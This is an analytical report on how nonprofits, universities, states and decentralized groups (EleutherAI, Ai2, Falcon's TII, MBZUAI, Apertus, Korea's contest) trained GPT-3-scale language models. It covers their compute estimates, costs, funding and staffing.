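Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected* gives the ministry's budget as 200 billion won, or about $150 million. Split evenly among five teams, that would be $30 million each, which is several times what Naver's largest HyperCLOVA run probably cost and ten times Cottier's estimate of the French state's computing grant for BLOOM. The companies' own spending is harder to establish. SK Telecom and Naver supplied their own chips for their models in the first year and also leased chips to the project, so some of the public money paid them for hardware they already had.

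At least two of the first five could build such models without the programme. Naver had done so in 2021. LG presented EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, two weeks before the ministry announced its choice. LG reports that the largest version, a dense model, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens. This implies 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, more than eight times GPT-3's total. LG's models became larger under the programme. iNews24's *LG, SKT and Upstage clear the second gate* (2026) quotes LG's co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, as saying that a much larger model was unavoidable if LG was to compete with the global leaders. LG might have built larger models without the programme, but later.

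The startups are better candidates for new builders. Upstage's best-known earlier model, SOLAR 10.7B, started from the weights of a model by the French company Mistral, but the programme required Upstage to train from scratch and gave it the chips to do so. Motif got its chips only in 2026 and by August had the highest index score in the contest. It had also applied in 2025, so it already had engineers and a plan, and the state mainly supplied the computing, as Zhipu.AI did for Tsinghua's team in 2022. Upstage and Motif both specialise in machine learning, and Upstage had raised far more than $10 million before the contest began, so Upstage, at least, fits Cottier's pattern of a well-funded company with state and academic partners.

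The government now doubts that the contest is enough. *Second round of the extended match* (Money Today, 2026) reports that the ministry is sceptical of spreading GPUs over several teams and is considering whether to back one large model. It still plans to choose two finalists in February 2027, and it has raised the support for each remaining team to about 1,000 B200 GPUs. But a separate programme for frontier models will start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), more than twenty times the contest's budget. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won will pay for 10,000 NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest for training data.

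Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that both programmes are worth running. He said companies and public institutions would probably choose the frontier model once it existed (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the two programmes serve different needs. The first contest is meant for everyday use in industry and government, he says, and the second for problems such as cybersecurity threats.

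The new programme will probably help startups less. The state will invest its money as equity, and participating companies must match it with private funds. The two finalists will get the first offer of a place. SK Telecom and LG belong to two of the country's largest business groups and might find trillions of won, but Upstage would almost certainly need a much richer partner.

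## EleutherAI and Ai2: groups that are neither companies nor states

EleutherAI began in July 2020, two months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, as a server on Discord, a chat service best known among video game players. Anyone could join. It was not a company and had no paid staff when it set out to replicate GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. They wanted a model like GPT-3 that anyone could use and examine.

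Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a nonprofit with paid staff, and has been funded mostly from the fortune of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. EleutherAI's largest model fell short of Cottier's threshold, while Ai2's largest models each used more than three times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Chips from Google and CoreWeave

Before their largest model, EleutherAI's volunteers released models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. Each was the largest English model of its type that the public could download at the time, apart from one 11-billion-parameter model that performed very badly. In this period the volunteers relied on a Google scheme, now called TPU Research Cloud, that gives researchers free access to Google's AI chips. According to Cottier, the scheme did not provide enough computing to train GPT-3.

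CoreWeave, an American company that was starting to rent out AI chips, then offered the group a cluster. According to Connor Leahy, CoreWeave had no engineers who knew how to train large language models, so the deal was that EleutherAI's members would test its hardware and work out what such training needed. In return, the group could train its model and give it away. CoreWeave would then buy more chips to rent to paying customers. Sid Black told Cottier that EleutherAI spent almost none of its own money on computing for the project.

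### How much compute GPT-NeoX-20B took

The result was GPT-NeoX-20B, which Black, Biderman and colleagues describe in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022). CoreWeave supplied twelve servers with eight A100 chips each. The team spread one copy of the model across the eight chips in each server and trained the twelve copies on different text. This kept the heaviest traffic between chips inside a server, where connections are fastest.

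The training text was the Pile, which EleutherAI had assembled from 22 sources, including scientific papers, books, web pages and computer code. Richer developers also used the Pile, including Meta, Tsinghua's team and AI21 Labs, which confirmed privately to Black and colleagues that it had trained Jurassic-1 on it.

Cottier estimated the training compute at 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 30% of GPT-3's. (One sentence in his report has the ratio upside down and puts it at three times GPT-3's.) His estimate seems too high. Black and colleagues planned 150,000 training steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion tokens in all. By the 6ND rule:

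C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (4.72 × 10¹¹) = 5.7 × 10²² FLOP

The hardware gives a second estimate. Each of the 96 chips did 117 trillion operations a second for 1,830 hours, for a total of 7.4 × 10²² operations. Most of the difference from the first estimate probably comes from recalculating intermediate results to save memory, as BLOOM's engineers also did. This repeats the prediction step, which adds 2 operations per parameter per token and brings the total to about 8ND, or 7.6 × 10²², close to the hardware figure.

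The 6ND estimate is the right one for comparing GPT-NeoX-20B with the other models on Cottier's list, and it puts the model 43% below his threshold, rather than the 7% implied by his own figure. Adding the 920 hours of testing and evaluation could raise the hardware-based estimate to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the definition counts only the final run. The case for excluding EleutherAI from the list is therefore stronger than it first appeared.

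GPT-NeoX-20B was also clearly weaker than GPT-3. In EleutherAI's tests without worked examples, GPT-3 scored higher on 14 of 16 language tasks. Most gaps were modest. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 75.2% and GPT-NeoX-20B got 72.0%. The widest gap was in factual recall, where GPT-3 got 40.9% on TriviaQA and GPT-NeoX-20B got 25.9%.

### What held the volunteers back

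Black told Cottier that the group had lacked computing power more than skill, and that with more GPUs from CoreWeave it "probably could have" replicated GPT-3. Cottier was somewhat sceptical, and in one place gave the claim a 65% probability. After reading a draft that included Cottier's doubts, Black put his own confidence at 40–50%.

The team was clearly short of computing power. It could not try different training settings at full size, so it picked a learning rate between the ones OpenAI had used for its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. A coding mistake gave each layer two separate rescaling steps instead of one shared step, and when the team noticed, the run was too far along to restart. Small experiments later suggested that the mistake made no difference. Although the team had designed the model to be good at programming, it skipped tests of that ability because they were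 harder and more expensive than it had expected.

EleutherAI spent only a third of its computing on tests and evaluation, whereas Cottier assumed that a typical project spends two thirds outside the final training run. Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, told him that the group had learned a lot from its smaller models and from talking to researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that it "probably got a bit lucky".

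Skill was a smaller problem, at least for a model of this size. Counting only useful work, each chip averaged about 90 trillion operations a second, or 29% of an A100's top speed. BLOOM's engineers, who were led by a company and had help from NVIDIA and Microsoft, achieved a similar 32%. Very few people did most of the work at EleutherAI. Black told Cottier that he had contributed the most and that Biderman, the second-largest contributor, had done less than half as much.

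Black's explanation, that EleutherAI needed more chips, is convincing for Cottier's threshold but much less certain for GPT-3 itself. To cross the threshold, EleutherAI only had to keep training the same model on the same 96 chips for about two more months. Matching GPT-3's compute at that speed would have taken 14 months in total. EleutherAI would also have had to train a model nearly nine times as large, and the failed trials of Tsinghua's team suggest that such a step is hard.

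Volunteers might also have lost interest in a longer project. Phang and colleagues write that members often started with enthusiasm but then drifted away, delivered late or did not deliver at all. Because the group discussed its ideas in public, outsiders could take them and publish first.

CoreWeave's gift of computing was small by industry standards. Including tests, it came to about 264,000 chip-hours, which would have cost roughly $770,000 at the Google Cloud price Cottier used. CoreWeave received engineering advice in return. EleutherAI's other supporters included Google's scheme, the AI company Stability AI, the cloud company Lambda Labs and the investor Nat Friedman.

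Cottier thought that by December 2022 a group like EleutherAI could match GPT-3 by following DeepMind's scaling law, if it could collect about a trillion tokens. EleutherAI instead designed its next family of models, Pythia, for studying how language models learn, and released it in 2023. The largest has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens using 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the compute used for GPT-NeoX-20B.

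### Ai2's OLMo models

Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014. Its language models, called OLMo (Olmo since the third version), are "fully open", meaning Ai2 publishes the training text, the code and intermediate copies of the model as well as the final weights. All the models in the table are dense. The token counts cover the main stage of training but not the shorter stages after it.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the 6ND rule (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
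|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | February 2024 | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | about 1 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | November 2024 | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | November 2024 | 13 billion | 5 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | November 2025 | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 0.8 |
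| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 |

The first OLMo is too close to the threshold to classify with confidence, but the OLMo 2 models are clearly above it, so a nonprofit had built a GPT-3-like model by November 2024. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was also trained with more compute than GPT-3.

Ai2 has published the most detail about the cost of Olmo 3. According to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished version, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. The time divides up as follows:

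- **Pretraining, about 44.5 days.** The model learned to predict 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. Ai2 used half of the cluster for the first nine and a half days and all of it for the next 35.
- **Midtraining, about 1.5 days.** Each half of the cluster trained a version of the model on 100 billion tokens that were rich in mathematics, code and question answering. The team then merged the two versions into one.
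- **Long documents, about 1 day.** Another 100 billion tokens taught the model to handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens.
- **Post-training, about 9 days.** The team trained the model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on problems with answers that a program can check. It ran each of these steps several times with different settings.

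In pretraining, each chip averaged about 300 trillion useful operations a second, counting the time lost to crashes. At that rate, the model passed Cottier's threshold on about the eighth day, when Ai2 was still using half of its chips.

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, based on 1,024 chips running for 56 days at $2 per chip-hour. The $2 is a market price, so Ai2 may have paid more or less. Cottier estimated that the final run of GPT-3 cost $12 million, though it used less than a third as much compute.

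*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists Olmo 3's chip-hours and cost under Olmo 3.1. But Ai2 trained the 3.1 versions after the 56 days, so they cost extra. The guide also lists DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, at $5.58 million, twice Olmo 3's figure for about three times the compute.

The $2.75 million mostly covers applying a recipe that Ai2 had already worked out. Ettinger and colleagues say it includes no substantial changes or new research ideas. If Cottier's factor of three for experiments and failures holds, all the computing cost about $8 million. Wages were another large expense for Ai2, whereas EleutherAI had got both its labour and its chips free. The report lists 30 people as core contributors, all of them at least partly at Ai2. At the $150,000 a year that Cottier assumed for an engineer, they would cost $4.5 million a year, more than the run itself.

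Olmo 3 is also a good model for its size. In Ai2's own tests, the 3.1 version scored 86.4% on MMLU, about twice GPT-3's score. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which has about as many parameters but trained on six times as many tokens, scored 88.8%. Olmo did better than Qwen on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, 78.1% to 70.9%, but worse in programming.

OLMo 2 32B scored 0.9% on the same mathematics problems, although its main training run used slightly more compute than Olmo 3's. Ai2 achieved most of Olmo 3's improvement through better training text and post-training that teaches the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Pretraining compute is much better evidence that Ai2 could train a model at this scale than of how good the model was.

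### Who paid for OLMo

Allen's money has always been Ai2's main source of funding, first through his company Vulcan and, after his death in 2018, through his estate. He also left instructions for a foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology, which has $3.1 billion. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* (2026) reports that the foundation is now Ai2's primary backer.

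Ai2 has trained models on computers provided by other organisations. For the first OLMo, it used LUMI, a publicly owned European supercomputer in Finland, and machines from the software company Databricks. It trained OLMo 2 32B in Google's cloud.

The largest outside award came in August 2025, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NVIDIA committed $152 million over five years to an Ai2-led project to build open models for scientists. The NSF is providing $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million, partly as its own hardware. The total averages about $30 million a year, or eleven times the quoted cost of Olmo 3 32B. Ai2 was already building models before the award, and had released OLMo 2 32B five months earlier.

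### Departures and new priorities in 2026

In March 2026 Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, who had been Ai2's chief executive; Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the work on OLMo; and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's work on models that handle images as well as text. News also emerged that month that the Fund for Science and Technology was changing how it supports Ai2. According to The Decoder, the fund is replacing annual funding with a process in which Ai2 submits proposals, and it prefers practical applications to expensive work on frontier models.

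In *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*, a report on the Taiwanese financial site Anue, 陳 goes further and claims that Ai2 made deep cuts to its open models and that nearly the whole core team left for Microsoft. That is probably an exaggeration. 陳 names four people, the fourth being the chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht. Of these, only Farhadi and Hajishirzi are among the Olmo 3 report's 67 authors, and neither is one of its 30 core contributors. Losing the person who ran the project still matters, but most of the engineers who trained the model are not among the four.

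陳 also reports that Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, thinks a nonprofit funded by charity can hardly compete with companies such as OpenAI, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a frontier model. He is right about frontier models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 36 times as much compute as Olmo 3 32B. But an organisation with Ai2's income can easily afford to train a model at several times GPT-3's scale, so if Ai2 stops making such models, the reason will be its funders' preferences more than the price.

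Ai2 has so far continued its open work. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive after Farhadi left, promised to continue the project with the NSF and NVIDIA. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 announced a series of open releases covering model training, research agents and systems that handle images. Some of its new funding is for applications. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google is giving the institute about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change.

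### Marin: a university project on Google's chips

Stanford University's Marin project is even more open about its work than Ai2. Its researchers post experiments online as they plan and run them, much as EleutherAI did on Discord. The Marin team reports training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 6.4 trillion tokens in 2025, which works out at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly four times the compute used to train GPT-3. It is also slightly more than Olmo 3 used, but the Olmo 3 base model does better in Ai2's own comparison.

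Google supplied the chips through TPU Research Cloud, a program that had been too small for EleutherAI's plans in 2021. The arrangement resembles GLM-130B's, except that Google didn't create the project and Stanford's researchers didn't do any of the work as Google interns. Some of Tsinghua's researchers did part of the work on GLM-130B as interns at Zhipu.

### Training over the internet

Some groups have tried to do without a single sponsor by combining machines in many places. This is very hard with ordinary training, because copies of the model must exchange gradients after every step, and an internet connection is far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Newer methods reduce the traffic by having each participant train a full copy of the model for many steps and then share only a compressed summary of what has changed. The system averages these summaries, and every participant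 updates its copy before the next round.

The American startup Prime Intellect used a method of this kind in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. The training used a trillion tokens and chips from contributors on three continents. It took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about the same as GPT-NeoX-20B and below the threshold.

Covenant-72B, from 2026, went past it. Its developers report 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, so:

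C ≈ 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is one and a half times GPT-3's compute. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run, and a blockchain system tracked contributions and rewarded them with cryptocurrency.

Each participant in the Covenant-72B training run had to supply a server full of data-centre chips, because the model's parameters alone fill 144 gigabytes. The participants also hoped to earn something, which makes them more like small suppliers than like EleutherAI's unpaid members. A startup, Covenant AI, organised the run and wrote the software. Covenant-72B shows that a GPT-3-like model no longer needs one owner with a large cluster, but it is weaker evidence that such a model can be built without a company.

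### Do these cases break the 2022 finding?

Cottier's claim covered only the two years after GPT-3's publication, so no later model can refute it, but Ai2 has made it out of date as a description of who builds GPT-3-like models. By early 2025 Ai2, which isn't a company, a university or a state body, had trained three dense models above the threshold without a company as a partner in Cottier's sense. It got chips from NVIDIA and Google, but most companies on his list also get chips from them, and he did not count a chip supplier as a co-developer of Meta's or AI21 Labs' models.

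The financial half of the finding has held up better. Ai2 has had far more than $10 million, and EleutherAI, the only group here with no money, did not reach the threshold. Marin fits Cottier's second category if Google counts as a partner, as it should if Zhipu.AI did. Covenant-72B might fit the first category, depending on how much capital Covenant AI had.

Ai2 depends on companies in a different way from EleutherAI. CoreWeave could decide whether GPT-NeoX-20B was built at all. No single company had that power over OLMo 2, but Microsoft could hire away the people who ran the programme, and NVIDIA now provides half of Ai2's largest outside award. Because Ai2 gives its models away, a successful model doesn't fund the next one, and Ai2 has to persuade a donor each time.

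## The United Arab Emirates: a state institute that built Falcon

In 2022 Cottier thought that states preferred to sponsor organisations that already had the right people rather than run such projects themselves. His main reason was that he expected leading AI companies to attract better researchers than a government laboratory, because they offered more prestige, pay and freedom, and less bureaucracy. He was also unsure whether a government could justify spending $10 million on a language model. He gave a 10% chance that a Western state agency would give an academic group that much for one within five years.

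The Abu Dhabi government set up the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body, in 2020. In 2023, TII released Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B, two dense models above Cottier's threshold, under its own name rather than sponsoring an outside group. However, most of the engineers who ran the training came from a French AI company, so TII's later models are better evidence that a state laboratory can build such models in-house.

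### Twelve times GPT-3's compute

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Falcon-180B took 43,500 petaflop-days of compute. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 6ND rule gives the same result.

| | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
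| Training tokens | 1.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| NVIDIA A100 chips | 384 | 384 | up to 4,096 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Multiple of GPT-3's compute | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Average score in TII's tests | 60.8 | 67.1 | 70.3 |

Falcon-180B is about the same size as GPT-3, but it trained on nearly twelve times as much text. It passed Cottier's threshold after about 93 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through its training. When Epoch AI counted large models in April 2024, Falcon-180B had used more compute than any other downloadable model, though GPT-4 had used roughly five times more. Later that month, Meta released Llama 3 70B, a downloadable model that had used more compute than Falcon-180B.

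Almazrouei and colleagues ranked Falcon-180B among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. That ranking was generous, since they compared it with GPT-4 on only a few tasks. In their own tests, it scored 3.2 points more than Falcon-40B, although it used about 16 times the compute. Falcon-40B already performed nearly as well as DeepMind's Chinchilla, which suggests that the smaller model would have been enough to outperform GPT-3.

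### Five trillion tokens of web pages

To follow DeepMind's revised scaling law, the Falcon team wanted trillions of tokens. Developers usually mixed web pages with hand-picked books, papers and conversations, but each hand-picked source takes work to prepare and adds little text.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how Penedo, Malartic and colleagues drew almost all their data from Common Crawl. They first blocked 4.6 million domains, mostly fraudulent or adult sites, then extracted the main text of each page and kept only English, which left 48% of the documents. Simple rules for spotting spam and repetition cut this to 23%. Finally, they removed near-identical pages and any long passages that appeared more than once, which left about 12%, or five trillion tokens.

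To check the new collection's quality, the team trained small models on different collections and compared their scores on language tasks. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% with the new collection and 57.9% with EleutherAI's partly curated Pile. The test was limited because the models were small and the tasks included no programming, but it supports Cottier's view that obtaining a trillion tokens would be less of an obstacle than obtaining the computing power. Almazrouei and colleagues used up to 20,000 ordinary processor cores to prepare the collection and considered the cost tiny compared with that of training.

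The team also gave away 600 billion of the tokens, enough for another developer to train a 28-billion-parameter model to Cottier's threshold without repeating any text.

Falcon's training data did not include Arabic, because the team considered only languages in the Latin alphabet. About 8% of the text was in European languages other than English. TII's first large models were therefore of little use to people who wanted to write in Arabic, the UAE's official language.

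### Renting chips from Amazon

TII trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon Web Services. It chose the version with 40 gigabytes of memory, which was cheaper and easier to get than the 80-gigabyte one. During training, one complete copy of the model and its running averages would have filled at least 90 of these chips. The team therefore divided each copy of the model among 64 chips, much as PanGu-α's developers had done, and ran 64 copies at once. It also divided the running averages among the copies, so that none had to store a full set.

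Renting created problems that the owner of a supercomputer would not have. Amazon's connections carried 50 gigabits a second per chip, a quarter of what the best clusters offered. Amazon also did not tell customers which machines were close together, so the team measured the connections and placed the busiest parts of the work accordingly. After every restart, the team got a new set of unidentified machines, which could include ones that had failed before, so it ran test calculations each time to find chips with damaged memory. Public training software didn't suit this setup well, so the engineers wrote their own, called Gigatron, and kept it private.

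Hugging Face put the training of Falcon-180B at about 7 million chip-hours. Each chip therefore averaged about 150 trillion useful operations a second, or 48% of its top speed. That is close to the 50% that Cottier expected only from leading laboratories. At the Google Cloud price he used, the run would have cost about $20 million, or $13 million with a one-year discount. TII may have negotiated a lower price with Amazon, but this single run probably still cost more than the $10 million that Cottier doubted a government could justify.

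### The engineers from LightOn

In December 2021 TII also signed a memorandum with LightOn, a Paris startup that first developed optical processors and turned to language models in 2020. TII (2021) announced that it would use LightOn's know-how to develop its own, and would start by building the largest Arabic language model to date. That model, Noor, followed in April 2022 and had 10 billion parameters.

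The two Falcon papers list different employers for the team. In June 2023 Penedo and colleagues listed five of their nine authors at LightOn and four at TII. In November the main Falcon paper listed all 14 of its authors at TII. The five from LightOn had some of the most important jobs. According to the second paper's list of contributions, Baptiste Pannier, Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow carried out the pretraining, and Pannier and Hesslow wrote the training software. Launay led the project with Ebtesam Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah of TII. Hesslow had also worked on BLOOM. TII's own researchers contributed more to the training text, the infrastructure and the later adaptation of the models.

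French Tech Journal reports that Launay, Hesslow, Pannier and a fourth colleague, Alessandro Cappelli, met at LightOn and later worked on Falcon at TII, so they may have changed employers at some point. But training ran from December 2022 to the first half of 2023, and the paper listing their LightOn affiliations came out that June, so they most likely did much of the work as LightOn employees. LightOn's *Planned Initial Public Offering on Euronext Growth Paris* (2024) also mentions an unnamed "research institute in EMEA" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) as an early user of the company's service for building custom models. TII would fit that description.

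Falcon-180B therefore looks like a joint project of a state and a company. Abu Dhabi's government supplied the money and part of the team, and kept control of the model. LightOn supplied people who knew how to train one. It was more than a supplier like Amazon, because its staff built and ran the training software. The project fits Cottier's second category if LightOn had more than $10 million in capital, which is unclear for a company that still had only 41 employees in 2024. Epoch AI counted two models by government institutions, presumably these two Falcons, but that label leaves out LightOn.

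The engineers didn't stay long. Kahn (2024) reports that by March 2024 the founders of a startup called Adaptive had worked on Falcon, moved together to Hugging Face and then raised $20 million for the startup. The founders include Launay, Hesslow, Pannier and Cappelli. Guilherme Penedo, the fifth LightOn author, also went to Hugging Face, where he helped build FineWeb, a public collection of web text larger than RefinedWeb. This fits Cottier's reasons for doubting in-house state laboratories, since TII could pay for scarce engineers but could not keep these ones once companies and investors wanted them.

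### Falcon without the LightOn team

TII kept building models after the LightOn researchers had gone. Its 2024 report on Falcon 2 includes Quentin Malartic, Ruxandra Cojocaru and Hamza Alobeidli among its authors, three of the four people whom Penedo and colleagues had listed at TII, but none of the five from LightOn. The model has 11 billion parameters, and TII reports training it on more than 5 trillion tokens. That takes at least 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 took.

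Falcon 2 is the clearest case so far of a state laboratory building a GPT-3-like model without an AI company as co-developer. TII released it in May 2024, six months before Ai2, a nonprofit, did the same with OLMo 2. Contractors may have helped without being listed as authors, but there is no sign of a partner with a role like LightOn's.

The table lists TII's main later models and those of MBZUAI, a university in the same city. The token counts come from the developers, and the compute figures are calculated with the 6ND rule.

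| Model | Released | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | TII | 11 billion | over 5 trillion | at least 3.3 × 10²³ |
| K2-65B | May 2024 | MBZUAI and Petuum | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 3 7B | December 2024 | TII | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-H1 34B | May 2025 | TII | 34 billion | up to 18 trillion | up to 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
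| K2-V2 | December 2025 | MBZUAI | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |

TII has not released a Falcon model with more than 180 billion parameters. It has instead trained smaller models, which cost less to run, on much more text. Falcon-H1 34B has about a fifth of Falcon-180B's parameters but took almost as much compute to train. It is a dense model that combines attention with another kind of layer, which keeps a running summary of the text so that long documents need less memory.

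In May 2025 TII released Falcon Arabic, which it made by training a Falcon 3 model further on Arabic text. In January 2026 it released Falcon-H1R 7B, a small Falcon-H1 model that it had trained further to reason step by step. Both start from TII's own weights, so they are evidence of continuing work but not of new training runs at GPT-3's scale.

### From royalties to an acceptable-use policy

TII changed the terms for its models several times. It released Falcon-40B in May 2023 under a licence that required commercial users to pay a 10% royalty on revenue above $1 million a year. Within days it dropped the royalty and switched to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A government institute with no need to recover its costs could afford this change more easily than a startup such as AI21 Labs.

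TII wrote a more restrictive licence for Falcon-180B, adding an acceptable-use policy and requiring separate permission for hosting. A cloud company needed that permission to offer the model to its own customers through an API, but a business could run it inside its own products without paying. Almazrouei and colleagues describe the whole family as permissively licensed, which is accurate for the two smaller models but overstated for the largest. TII released Falcon 2 and its successors on terms adapted from Apache 2.0, again with an acceptable-use policy, which is as hard to enforce as BLOOM's restrictions.

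### K2: a university with corporate partners

MBZUAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a graduate university that the Abu Dhabi government founded in 2019. Its K2 models are unrelated to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The university built K2-65B with Petuum, an American AI startup that had raised more than $100 million, so the model fits Cottier's pattern of a well-funded company working with academia. Eric Xing, the university's president, had co-founded Petuum, so the two partners already had ties, as Tsinghua and Zhipu.AI did.

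MBZUAI released the next K2 model, K2 Think, in September 2025 with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and ran it on chips from the American firm Cerebras. K2 Think is not a second case of building a model from scratch, because its developers started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and trained them further. Alibaba had already done the expensive part of the training.

K2-V2 is a stronger example of what the university can do. MBZUAI trained it from scratch and presents it as the work of its own Institute of Foundation Models. Training took 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 16 times as much compute as GPT-3 and more than any Falcon. MBZUAI also publishes the model's training text, training code and intermediate copies, much as Ai2 does, while TII released only about an eighth of the English web text it had prepared for Falcon. In January 2026 MBZUAI based a second version of K2 Think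 on K2-V2, so K2 Think no longer depends on Alibaba's weights.

### American chips

Both TII and MBZUAI still depend on foreign hardware. TII rented NVIDIA A100s in data centres run by Amazon. But unlike EleutherAI, TII was a paying customer and could have switched to another cloud company.

TII could not have avoided the American government so easily. In October 2023, a month after it released Falcon-180B, the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE, among other countries. A developer can rent chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them, but it then relies on a foreign company that has to follow American law. The UAE has since negotiated with Washington for more chips, and in May 2025 the two governments announced a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Chips in the UAE would still come from American companies, on terms that the US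 government approves.

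## Apertus: two Swiss universities and a national supercomputer

Apertus is a family of language models from two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released it on 2 September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained the models on a public supercomputer, and nearly all its members worked or studied at universities or at CSCS. By contrast, Abu Dhabi's institute had rented chips from Amazon for Falcon-180B and relied on engineers from a French company.

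The project is part of the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme led by EPFL and ETH Zurich. According to EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*, anyone can download the weights, intermediate copies of the models, the training code and the recipes for rebuilding the training text. The licence is Apache 2.0, which has none of BLOOM's restrictions on use.

### Twenty times GPT-3's compute

Both models are dense, and the team trained each on 15 trillion tokens. For the larger one, the 6ND rule gives:

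C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 20 times GPT-3's compute and 1.7 times Falcon-180B's. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), gives a slightly higher figure, 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it includes attention and other steps that the rule leaves out. The smaller model took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's total, so both Apertus models are GPT-3-like.

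The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The team left out websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away. Developers who respect such requests usually check them only when they collect a page, but the Swiss team applied the requests in force in January 2025 to pages collected in earlier years as well.

The Apertus project also tried to stop its models from reciting their training text. During training, about 2% of tokens are left out of the prediction error. The 50 tokens before a token determine whether it is left out, so a repeated passage has the same gaps every time, and the model can't learn the missing words from that passage. In tests, this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

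The Swiss team originally planned to train Apertus on 9 trillion tokens. Many developers lower the learning rate gradually throughout training, which requires choosing the end point in advance. The team kept it constant until about the last tenth of the run, so it could add 6 trillion tokens without starting again.

### Alps, a supercomputer built for science

CSCS operates the supercomputer, called Alps, for researchers in many fields, including weather and climate. Alps has 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining an H100-generation GPU with an ordinary processor. Training of the larger Apertus model started on 2,048 of these chips and moved to 4,096 after 4.4 trillion tokens.

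When all 4,096 chips ran together, each processed 723 tokens a second. By the 6ND rule, that is about 304 trillion useful operations a second, or 31% of the chip's top speed. Ai2 got nearly the same from its H100s for Olmo 3. At that rate, the 4,096 chips need 22 hours to pass Cottier's threshold. They lost some time waiting for one another, so each did about 80% as much work as it would have in a group of 32, the smallest group that could hold the model.

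Reaching that speed took months of repairs, which Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. Early runs sped up and slowed down unpredictably. One of the main causes was that thousands of chips were reading the training text from disks that other scientists were also using. CSCS moved the roughly 63 terabytes of text to faster solid-state storage and kept the saved copies of the model on hard disks.

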